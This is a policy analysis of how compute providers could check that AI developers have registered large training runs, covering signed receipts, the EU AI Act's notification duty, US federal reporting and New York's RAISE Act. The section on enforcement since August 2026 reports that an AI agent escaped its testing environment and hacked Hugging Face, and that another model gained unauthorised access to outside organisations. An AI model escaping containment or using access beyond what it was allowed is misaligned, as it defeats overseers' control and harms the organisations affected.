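The provider already knows about the run because it is renting out the chips. The developer will mainly want to keep the run secret from competitors and withhold details the provider does not need, such as the total number of operations planned or the model's purpose.

A developer could give the compute provider its company identifier and a reference for the training run, which the provider would submit to the regulator's database. The database would answer only yes or no, depending on whether they match a current registration. If the references were six-digit numbers, a competitor could use a program to try all million of them and discover that a rival had registered a run. A random 128-bit reference has about 3.4×10^38 possible values, too many to try, so only someone who had received it from the developer could get a yes. The database should give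 the same no for an unregistered company and for a wrong reference, because different answers would reveal which companies had registered.

A signed receipt can reveal just as little if it allows selective disclosure, which lets the developer choose which details to show. In one version, the regulator signs a list of fingerprints, one for each detail that the developer may want to hide. The developer reveals only some details, such as the run's reference, and the provider checks that their fingerprints are on the list. Each fingerprint is computed from the detail and a random number, because otherwise the provider could guess a hidden total, such as 2×10^26 operations, and test the guess against the list.

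Checking whether a receipt is still valid can also reveal information. *Token Status List* (2024), a draft from the internet standards body IETF, notes that live queries about website certificates reveal to a third party which site someone wants to visit. Longley and colleagues give the example of someone showing a driver's licence at a bar to prove their age, where a live check could reveal the visit to the licensing office. A shared status list avoids this because the verifier downloads everyone's entries at once. The developer can also send a recent signed copy of the list with its receipt, so the provider does not have to contact the regulator, but the copy may be slightly out of date.

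These methods would give AI developers less privacy than they give drivers. Longley and colleagues warn that a list protects privacy less well when the issuer has issued few credentials, and a register of very large training runs might have only a few dozen entries. An outsider who saw one entry change could make a good guess at which company it belonged to. However, there is less need to hide the check from the regulator, which already knows about the run and may have good reason to know where it takes place. A closed database with long random references would be enough to keep competitors out.

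### An invented case

In a hypothetical country, the law requires developers to notify a regulator before they start any run above 10^26 operations. On 3 March, Alder Infrastructure, a subsidiary of the developer Alder AI, orders 60,000 B200 chips from the provider Northcloud for 60 days from 1 June. The order comes to 86.4 million chip-hours, about four times the 21 million at which Northcloud starts to ask questions. At 40% utilisation, the chips would perform 2.8×10^26 operations. Alder has not settled its plans and does not have to notify anyone yet, so Northcloud signs the contract on condition that it sees a receipt before the run starts. It also gives Alder an order code.

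On 15 May Alder AI notifies the regulator, whose computer checks that the form is complete and returns a signed receipt within minutes. No official has reviewed the run. Three days later Alder AI sends Northcloud the receipt, along with a signed statement that Alder Infrastructure is renting the chips on its behalf. Northcloud verifies both signatures and checks the contents of the receipt.

| Detail | What the receipt shows | What Northcloud compares it with |
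| --- | --- | --- |
| Company | Alder AI's identifier | The identifier in Alder AI's statement |
| Run | A random reference and the order code | The code it issued in March |
| Planned operations | "Above 10^26", with the exact figure hidden | Its own estimate of 2.8×10^26 |
| Validity | 15 May to 31 July | The rental period, 1 June to 30 July |
| Status | Position 48,213 on the status list | That day's list, which has a zero there |

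Everything matches, and Northcloud approves the run on 19 May. It keeps the receipt, the statement and a copy of that day's status list in case an auditor asks for them.

The run starts on 1 June and passes 10^26 operations about three weeks later. On 24 June the status list has a one at Alder's position, which means the regulator has revoked the receipt. Northcloud does not stop the run at once, because the registration itself may still be valid. Longley and colleagues similarly note that a university may have to revoke a digital credential because its signing method is no longer secure, but the graduate still has the degree. In this case, the regulator fears that someone has stolen its private key, so it has revoked every receipt it signed with that key. Alder gets a new receipt the next day, within the five days the contract allows.

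If the regulator had withdrawn the registration, Alder could not have obtained a new receipt. Northcloud would have had to cut off access after five days, and Alder would have saved a copy of the half-trained model, hoping to continue later. At an assumed price of $3 per chip-hour, the idle chips would cost $4.3 million a day, so the contract should specify who pays.

In July, hardware faults delay the run and Alder asks to keep the chips until 12 August. Its receipt expires on 31 July, so Alder updates its notification and sends Northcloud a new receipt, valid until 31 August. When the run ends on 12 August, Alder decides to rent the same chips for another two months to train a second model. The receipt still has 19 days left, but Northcloud issues a new order code for the new rental, and Alder has to notify the regulator again to get a receipt that contains that code.

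## The EU duty to notify the Commission of systemic-risk models

The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of their most capable general-purpose models, often before training is complete, but they do not need the Commission's permission to train. A compute provider could ask customers to prove that they have notified the Commission. The Act does not require providers to ask, however, and the Commission does not appear to issue any document designed to serve as proof.

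### Which models the duty covers

The duty applies only to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn a written prompt into images or video. A model that can only forecast the weather or play chess falls outside the definition, however large it is.

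Article 51 of the Act classifies a model in this group as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 operations in total.

The Commission can change this threshold without a new law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's plans for the year. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite calls for one from experts and EU governments. If the threshold were higher, a compute provider would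 have to ask fewer customers.

### When the developer has to notify

Article 52 requires the developer to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met" (European Commission, *Article 52*). Recital 112, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives the reason for the second condition. Developers reserve computing power long in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will cross the threshold.

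Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer should estimate the total computation a model will take, including later stages, before starting the large pre-training run that gives the model its general abilities. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it is below, the developer should track the computation it uses and notify the Commission as soon as it expects to cross the threshold. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states more simply that developers must notify "when developing a model with systemic risk", and adds that this includes open-source models.

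The estimate therefore comes before training, but the developer can lawfully notify the Commission after training has started. Suppose a developer estimates on 1 September that a model will take 3×10^25 operations to train, and starts training on 5 September using 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation. The model passes 10^25 operations after about three days and finishes training after nine, on about 13 September, before the two weeks end on 15 September. The developer would find it hard to justify waiting that long, because it must notify "without delay". But a compute provider that asked for proof on 5 September might find that the developer had not yet notified the Commission and was still within the rules.

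This problem is smaller for the largest runs. A developer that plans to use 10^26 operations will know months ahead, even from a rough estimate, that it will pass the 10^25 threshold. Its two-week deadline for notifying the Commission should therefore fall well before training starts.

Under the guidelines, the notification should give the estimated number of operations to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25, and explain how the developer reached the estimate. It need not include the name of the compute provider, the location of the chips or the dates of the run, so even a full copy might not show which rental it concerns.

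The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission has announced that it will enforce the Act based on the guidelines, so a developer that disregards them risks a fine.

### Contested classifications and designation

A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue in its notification that the model presents no systemic risk, but the burden of proof is on the developer. Under the guidelines, it would normally try to show that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using test results or, for an unfinished model, forecast results. The comparison is with the best models at the time of notification, so a model that counted as advanced in 2025 might not count a year later. The Commission does not accept safeguards as an argument, because a model with good safeguards still has the risks they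 are meant to control.

The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the developer, but the developer must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it first sends the developer a draft decision and hears its reply. The outcome matters little for a registration check, since the developer has notified the Commission either way.

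The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk without a notification. If a developer fails to report a model above the threshold, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer. It can designate a model below the threshold too, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. In that case, the developer's duties begin when it learns of the decision, and it must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. A compute provider could not foresee a designation below the threshold from the size of the training run.

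### The public list

Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets and confidential business information. A compute provider could check such a list without asking anyone, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. The Commission's page on Article 52, which gives the law as of 27 July 2026, links to the guidelines but not to a list.

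Some websites claim that the Commission designated several models in May 2026. No such decision appears on the Commission's page, so the claim is best disregarded unless the Commission confirms it.

Even a complete list would be of limited use before training. Article 52 sets no deadline for adding a model to the list after its developer notifies the Commission, and the existence of an unannounced model may be a trade secret. The list would also leave out models whose developers had notified the Commission as required but successfully contested the classification.

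### Further training and modified models

Because a developer's later training counts as part of the same model, a single notification can cover years of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, even if the developer sells the results under several names. A compute provider that hosts only a later stage should ask for the original model's notification, which may be more than a year old. The provider may have trouble identifying that model. The European Commission acknowledges in its FAQ that outsiders may need unpublished technical details to judge whether a release is a new model.

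For models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The guidelines apply this grace period to everything the developer does with such a model, so a developer that is still training one may have no notification to show until then.

A company that modifies another developer's systemic-risk model must notify the Commission of the new version once its own training uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The company often will not know how much computation the original took. If it cannot estimate the figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 operations.

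Because of this substitution, a company that does not know how much computation the original model took can become responsible after much less training of its own than a company that does. If the original model took 9×10^25 operations, a company that knows this becomes responsible when its own training passes 3×10^25. A company that does not know becomes responsible at about 3.3×10^24. A compute provider that asked only customers with runs above 10^25 would miss the second company.

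It could also miss a company that starts from a smaller model. Under the guidelines, a developer must count the computation used to train any existing model whose parameters it builds on. If that model took 6×10^24 operations and the developer adds 5×10^24, the total of 1.1×10^25 crosses the threshold, although neither run does alone. The Commission expected few modifications on this scale when it issued the guidelines, but wrote the rule with future growth in mind.

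The company that rents the chips may not be the one that must notify the Commission. If one company commissions a model from another and sells it under its own name, the commissioning company must notify, even though the other company does the training. In a consortium, the duty usually falls on the coordinator. Developers from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they put a model on the market, and the representative may submit the notification. The compute provider would then need a statement linking the name on the notification to the one on the rental contract.

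### Runs that need no notification

A customer can plan a training run of more than 10^25 operations without having a duty to notify the Commission. The table applies the Act, as the Commission interprets it, to nine invented cases.

| Planned run above 10^25 operations | Does the developer have to notify? |
| --- | --- |
| A chatbot model trained in Texas for sale in the EU | Yes |
| A model trained in Sweden for sale only in Asia, with EU use clearly excluded | No |
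| A model that can only forecast the weather | No |
| A model built solely for scientific research and never released | No |
| An in-house model that is essential to a service for EU customers | Yes |
| An in-house model that only the developer's own researchers use | Probably not |
| A model that the developer has not yet decided whether to release | Disputed |
| Further training of a model that the developer has already notified | No new notification |
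| Further training of a model on the EU market since before August 2025 | Not until August 2027 |

The first two cases differ because the duty depends on where the developer supplies the model, not where it trains it. A compute provider in Sweden may therefore host very large runs that the Commission never hears about. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the original developer is still responsible, unless it has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the company selling the product takes on the duty. A compute provider can check this exemption fairly easily by asking the developer for the licence terms that exclude the EU.

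In-house models are harder to classify. The European Commission treats internal use as placing a model on the market "at least" if the use is essential for a product or service supplied to others in the EU, or if it affects the rights of people there. A model that screens job applicants in France would qualify. A model that only helps the developer's engineers probably would not, although the Commission could go further under the words "at least". A model that writes training data for the developer's commercial models falls between these cases. The Commission could argue that this work is essential to the commercial product, and the developer could reply that no customer uses the in-house model.

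The Act also has two exclusions for research. One covers models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development. Developers can easily lose this exclusion. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that the Act may apply to researchers who publish their work on platforms such as GitHub or Hugging Face, as many do alongside a scientific paper.

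The other exclusion could affect far more training runs. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Every commercial model is in development before its release, so the Act, read literally, would not cover any model during its training. Zhang Ying makes a similar argument in the legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (Huxiu, 2026). Zhang notes that the Act also defines the responsible company as one that places a model on the market, and concludes that the Act may not reach powerful models that a company never intends to release.

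The definitions firmly support this argument, but it fits badly with Article 52. A new model normally crosses the threshold during training, before anyone can buy it. If the duty to notify began only at release, the words "it becomes known that it will be met" would apply to almost nothing except further training of models already on sale. Recital 112 also supports the earlier date, because it refers to what developers know before training is complete.

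The Commission tries to reconcile the two provisions by looking at the developer's intent. In its guidelines, it expects a notification from developers that are training, or planning to train, a systemic-risk model "with a view to placing the model on the market". This works reasonably well for companies that train models to sell them, but it does not settle the case of a company that has not decided whether to market its model. A compute provider also has no means of checking what a customer intends.

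### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not punish anyone for ignoring it. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models, require developers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

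The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, did not weaken these powers. It postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in employment and policing, but it kept the August 2026 start of enforcement for general-purpose models, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission's consolidated text marks the Omnibus's additions and amendments, and it marks none in Article 52.

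The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, began by requesting information from developers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Huxiu puts the number of recipients at more than 30.

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 may show how far the Commission's powers extend into a developer's research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) describes how an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests.

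Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The investigations could open in December or January. The Commission has officially confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The dispute centres on the research exemption. Both incidents happened during testing, and lawyers argue that the exemption puts testing beyond the Act's reach. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the plans disagree and think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* notes that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, although it is unclear whether an agent's escape from a closed test would count as such testing.

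If the Commission's view prevails, a developer will find it much harder to claim that an unreleased model needs no notification. Developers will probably try to extend the ruling to the duty to notify in Article 52 if the lawyers' view prevails instead, but they might not succeed, because that duty has its own wording about thresholds that a model has yet to reach. Until a court decides, a compute provider should treat a developer's claim that it is "still doing research" as legally unsettled and keep a written record of it.

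### What a developer could show a compute provider now

The Act's rules on general-purpose models bind only the companies that develop such models or have them developed. For example, the European Commission says that an employer that buys its staff licences for a model does not have to verify that the model complies with the Act. A compute provider that wanted to check a developer's registration would have to write the check into its rental contracts.

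The contract could also deal with the two-week delay by requiring the developer to notify the Commission before the compute provider hands over the chips. Article 52 only sets a deadline for the notification, so a developer can send it sooner.

The developer could then sign a statement that it has notified the Commission and attach a copy of the notification, or explain why it does not have to notify. The compute provider could compare the number of operations given in the copy with its own estimate for the rental, and a large difference would be a good reason to ask questions. The copy would not prove that the Commission had received the notification.

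The Commission's submission system could help a compute provider check that a developer has notified the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, developers must send their notifications through EU SEND, a platform that protects the confidentiality, integrity and authenticity of documents. These protections serve the developer and the Commission, but a compute provider can't access the exchange. The developer could forward any confirmation it receives from the platform, but an ordinary screenshot or email would be easy to forge. A compute provider with serious doubts could ask the developer to show the submission in its EU SEND account during a video call, which is clumsy but harder to fake.

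A developer that has contested its model's classification would have better evidence, a formal decision from the Commission. Few developers are likely to have one, and it may arrive long after training has started. Any developer could ask the AI Office to confirm in writing that it received the notification, but Article 52 does not require the office to do so. The office probably won't answer a compute provider that asks it directly, because the Commission has to keep developers' information confidential.

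For now, the best available check is probably a signed statement and a copy of the notification, both delivered before the run. This would catch developers that had overlooked the duty, but not those willing to forge a document.

EU SEND could automatically return a receipt with the Commission's electronic seal for each notification, which would make forgery much harder. If the receipt included the compute provider's order code, it would also link the notification to the rental, which the current notification does not do. The Commission already decides how developers submit their documents, so it could probably introduce such a receipt without amending the Act. Requiring compute providers to ask for the receipt, or to refuse customers without one, would need new legislation.

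The Commission could also accept short declarations of exemption through EU SEND and return them with the same seal. The AI Office would then know who had claimed an exemption and could investigate if the model later appeared on the EU market.

A compute provider that suspects a developer of giving a false answer may already have a way to report it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a secure whistleblower tool for people "working with" developers of general-purpose models. The phrase seems broad enough to include a cloud company's staff, although the Commission may have meant only the developers' own employees.

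## US federal reporting under Executive Order 14110 and after its repeal

The United States began collecting reports about large training runs in January 2024, about 18 months before the EU's duty to notify took effect. President Biden had ordered the reports in October 2023 through Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. By then the Commerce Department had carried out one mandatory survey and proposed a quarterly reporting rule, which it never finalised. The survey answers were confidential, so a compute provider could not have used them to check a customer.

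### What developers and cluster owners had to report

Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from AI developers and from the owners of large computing clusters. Section 4.2 covered any company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown an intent to develop one. The order defined such a model as a broadly trained one with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, or could easily be modified to do so. Such tasks include helping non-experts make biological weapons and finding software flaws for cyberattacks.

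Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA.

The biological threshold of 10^23 operations would have been very hard to build into a registration check. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform that many operations in about three days, and a large cloud company has many customers who rent that much computing power. The provider cannot see whether the data are DNA sequences or English text, so it would have had to question all of these customers to find the few with biological models.

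Developers had to report their current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights (its parameters), and how they protected the training and the weights from theft and interference. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities.

Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large cluster had to report its location and total computing power. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, had network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. That capacity takes about 100,000 H100s or 44,000 B200s. The network condition helped separate clusters that can train a single model from data centres full of unrelated servers.

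This duty applied to compute providers as well as developers with their own data centres. The Commerce Department could therefore have compared the two sets of reports and asked questions if a provider declared a huge cluster that no developer appeared to be using. But the order did not require providers to name their customers, so the department would have had to find out who was renting the chips.

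### The proposed quarterly reports

On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, proposed a permanent version of the reporting requirements in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the main threshold and changed several of the other tests.

| Test | Order of October 2023 | Proposed rule of September 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
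| Training | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Training on biological data | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Cluster's peak speed | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
| Cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Cluster's location | A single data centre | No condition |

Sparsity lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero, and manufacturers often advertise the higher speed that results. At the advertised speed, 60,000 H100s would exceed the cluster limit, but at the Bureau's figure they would reach only about 60% of it. Dropping the single-data-centre condition would have brought in clusters spread over several buildings, if the links between them were fast enough.

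The proposal also set a convention for counting operations. Chips usually multiply two numbers and add a third in a single step, and the Bureau would have counted this as two operations. A developer that counted it as one would halve its total and could wrongly conclude that it was below the threshold. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, commented that companies calculate computation in different ways and asked for a consistent baseline. The Bureau's convention provided part of that baseline, but the proposal did not explain how to treat failed experiments or artificial training data. The European Commission's guidelines later did.

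It was also unclear whether operations from separate training runs counted together toward the threshold. The order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, while the proposed rule applied to any training run above that number. The rule defined training broadly enough to include later fine-tuning, but it did not require developers to add up separate runs. A model that crossed the threshold in stages would have been covered by the order but arguably not by the rule.

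Companies would have had to email the Bureau by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October if they were carrying out such a run, acquiring such a cluster or planning to do either within six months. The Bureau would then have sent questions about the subjects in the executive order and anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. The company would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and seven days to clarify an unclear one.

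Suppose a developer planned in March to start a run on 1 August. It would notify the Bureau on 15 April, and if questions arrived on 1 May, it would have to answer by 31 May, two months before the run. But a developer that decided on 20 April to start on 1 June would not have to notify the Bureau until 15 July. With 100,000 H100s, it could finish the run before the end of June. A compute provider that asked for proof on 1 June would find no notification, even though the developer had not breached the rule. Such cases would have been rare, because developers usually plan their clusters at least three months ahead, but the possible delay was much longer than the EU's two weeks.

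The proposal would also have required a company that had reported a run or a cluster to confirm, in each of the next seven quarters, that it had nothing new to report. Failing to email the Bureau during that time would itself have been a breach. If a company had never reported, the Bureau still could not have inferred anything from its not sending an email.

The rule would have covered US citizens and permanent residents, companies organised under US law, including their foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. An American company would have had to report a run in Norway, but a Norwegian company renting chips in Iowa from its Oslo office would not. The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that responding would take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. At the time, virtually every model in use had been trained with less computation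 than the 10^26 threshold.

### What the government collected before the repeal

In late January 2024, without waiting for the rule, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced that her department would use the Defense Production Act to make companies report, according to Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). On 26 January, the Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning the models in question. Within days, the White House said these companies "now must share" the information, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024). The Bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) later described the survey as a pilot.

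The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support national defence. The Bureau therefore justified its proposed rule by arguing that makers of military equipment would need advanced AI models, so the government had to know who was building them and whether the models were reliable and secure. The provisions it relied on let it ask questions, inspect records and take testimony. They gave it no role in approving training runs, so the American scheme required notification rather than a licence.

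Companies answered the survey. In October 2024, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) announced that companies had reported their red-team test results, their plans to train powerful models and the large clusters they had. The department did not say which companies had reported or how many. The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 filing, *National Security and Critical Technology Assessments of the U.S. Industrial Base*, lists a "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Assessment" among the surveys the Bureau had conducted. These documents are good evidence for one round of reports. There is no sign of a second, and the quarterly reports never began.

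The public could comment on the proposed rule until 11 October 2024. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal in November 2024 in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. On the day he took office in January 2025, Trump issued Order 14148, which rescinded Order 14110 and with it the instruction the rule was meant to carry out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Bureau does not appear to have finalised the rule or formally withdrawn it.

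The Bureau's power to send surveys did not depend on Order 14110. In its 2025 filing, the Bureau asked to renew its general permission for mandatory industry surveys, citing the Defense Production Act and an older executive order. A future administration could probably send AI developers another survey without a new law, as long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the Act in force. That would be the quickest way to restart federal reporting, but the reports would again be secret.

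### Why a compute provider could not have checked a report

In the summer of 2024, the Bureau could not have told a provider whether a customer renting 100,000 H100s had answered the survey. The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from disclosing confidential survey information unless the president determines that withholding it would harm national defence. The Bureau's policy is to share answers outside the government only in aggregate. A provider could have learned nothing about its own customer from combined figures for at most 15 companies.

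In an earlier survey under the same programme, the Bureau of Industry and Security assured companies that even their participation was exempt from freedom-of-information requests. If it treated the AI survey the same way, such a request would not have revealed whether a developer had answered or what it said.

The proposed rule would not have changed this, because it provided for no public register, registration number or receipt. The developer would have sent an email, and the first sign that it had arrived would have been a list of questions from the Bureau. The confidentiality rules restrict what the government may disclose, so the developer could probably have shown both messages to its provider. As in the EU, these copies would have been easy to forge, and the provider would have had no official source to check them against.

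The Bureau could have solved this without sharing its files by answering each notification with a digitally signed receipt. Nothing in the proposal suggests that the Bureau considered doing so, probably because it wanted the information for its own use and did not expect cloud companies to act on it.

### The plan to make cloud companies report foreign customers

A separate proposal would have given compute providers a much larger role. It began with Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed in January 2021 after hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks, partly through Microsoft's cloud services. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The effort stalled when the industry objected. Biden's Order 14110 revived it and added reports on foreign customers' training runs.

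The U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) published the combined proposal on 29 January 2024. According to *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024), a provider would have had to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, telephone number and internet addresses, and identify the people who ultimately owned the account. If the customer was training a large model, the provider would also have had to report the expected amount of computing power, the start and end dates, details of the model and the customer's record on cybersecurity.

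Until the department set its own test, a run counted for this purpose under Order 14110 only if it took more than 10^26 operations and used a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A run that used just as much computation over a longer time on a smaller cluster would not have counted.

According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, the provider would have had to report whenever it had "knowledge" of a transaction that could result in such a run. Knowledge would have included awareness that such a transaction was highly probable. The government could have inferred that awareness from wilful blindness, so a provider could not have avoided the duty to report by choosing not to investigate. A registration check would benefit from the same definition.

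Order 14110 also called for a rule on foreign resellers that came close to making access to chips depend on reporting. American providers would have had to forbid a foreign reseller to offer their services unless the reseller reported every large training run by a foreign customer. The reseller would have sent each report to the provider, which would have passed it on to the Commerce Department, so the provider could easily have verified that a report existed. But the provider would have been checking the reseller's report, because the developer would not have had to notify anyone.

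The government could also have ordered a provider to refuse a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that the proposal allowed "special measures" to restrict malicious foreign actors' access to American cloud services. Allison and Triolo say these measures could have forced a provider to close an account or stopped it from opening one. The government would have based its decision on who the customer was or where it came from, not on whether the customer had registered.

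Critics doubted that providers could supply reliable information. Allison and Triolo note that a cloud company can see when a customer uses a great deal of computing power, but would have to rely on the customer for details of safety tests and past security breaches. A group of French experts warned President Macron that the plan threatened privacy and trade secrets and could strengthen American dominance in AI. In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen supported the identity checks but recommended that the United States delay monitoring AI training until its allies adopted similar rules.

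Allison and Triolo answer these objections with a proposal very close to a registration check. They suggest that developers report to their own national governments, which would share selected information with one another. American cloud companies would then validate "that notifications have taken place", without routinely sending details of foreign training runs to the US government. The proposal appeared in April 2024, a month after Heim and colleagues proposed that providers ask for proof of notification. Part of the case for it is diplomatic, because a French developer would probably rather show an American provider a receipt from a European regulator than have the provider describe its plans to the US government. The proposal depends on each country having a register or issuing receipts, and the United States did neither.

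Officials had hoped to issue final rules by the end of 2024. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the text as proposed, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have finalised it since. The repeal of Order 14110 removed the instruction to report training runs, but the identity checks are based on Trump's 2021 order, so the department could probably still adopt them. They are less necessary now because the export rule of November 2026 already requires data centres to find out who owns or controls their customers.

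### Federal policy and pre-emption in 2026

In June 2026, the Trump administration issued Order 14409, which sets up a voluntary process for giving the government access to the most advanced models before their release. The order rules out licensing and preclearance (official approval in advance), according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An earlier outline gave the government 90 days to assess a model, but the final order allows less time.

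This order is a poor basis for a registration check. If a developer has no duty to take part, a provider cannot treat its failure to do so as a breach. A rule that withheld chips until the developer had contacted the government would also closely resemble preclearance, even if the government had no power to refuse. Supporters could answer that requiring proof of notification is different from requiring approval, but an act of Congress would make their position much stronger.

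One candidate is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 269-page draft published on 4 June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year would have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Violations of the safety requirements could cost up to $1 million a day. A compute provider could easily find a published framework, but it would show only that the developer has a policy and would give no evidence about the training run the provider is being asked to host.

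The draft's larger effect could be to pre-empt, or override, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people use the models. In an explanatory document, Trahan's office says the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It describes the result as federal standards on transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection, which state attorneys general could still enforce. The standards it lists do not include registration. Roll Call notes that the draft itself does not distinguish between federalising a law and pre-empting it.

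If Congress overrode New York's law without creating a federal equivalent, providers could lose New York's public register of large frontier developers as a source. States would also be unable to create their own registers for three years. Brad Carson, who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the draft would turn the current minimum standards into a maximum. Obernolte supports it because he says companies need one clear federal framework. A single federal register would be simpler to check than several state ones, but only if Congress created it.

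It is less clear what would happen to a state law that required compute providers to check registrations. A state could argue that such a law regulates the rental of chips, not the development of models. A developer would reply that the law applies only to training runs and exists to control who may carry them out. The developer's argument seems stronger, so a state that wanted the check would probably have to wait until the three years end or persuade Congress to write an exception.

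*A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The draft would legally require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in court. The draft would also override state AI laws. Negotiators had not published a text by 14 September and were still arguing about who should run the safety tests.

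A power to block releases comes close to licensing, but it applies after training, when the compute provider has already supplied the chips. The Senate draft would help with a registration check only if it also required developers to give notice of their training runs. There is a reason to add that requirement, since the government can hardly test a model before release if it does not know the model exists. But developers could meet that need by giving notice shortly before release, which would be too late for a compute provider to check before training.

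## New York's public register of large frontier developers

From 1 January 2027, New York law will require the largest AI developers to file a disclosure statement before they train or run a frontier model even partly in the state. The state must publish a list of those that have filed, so a compute provider will be able to look up a customer in minutes. Neither the EU nor the US federal government has given providers anything as easy to check. But the list will not identify individual training runs, and some companies that can afford a very large run will not have to file.

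The rule is section 1428 of New York's General Business Law, part of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in its final form on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

### What a developer has to file

Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The developer files the statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

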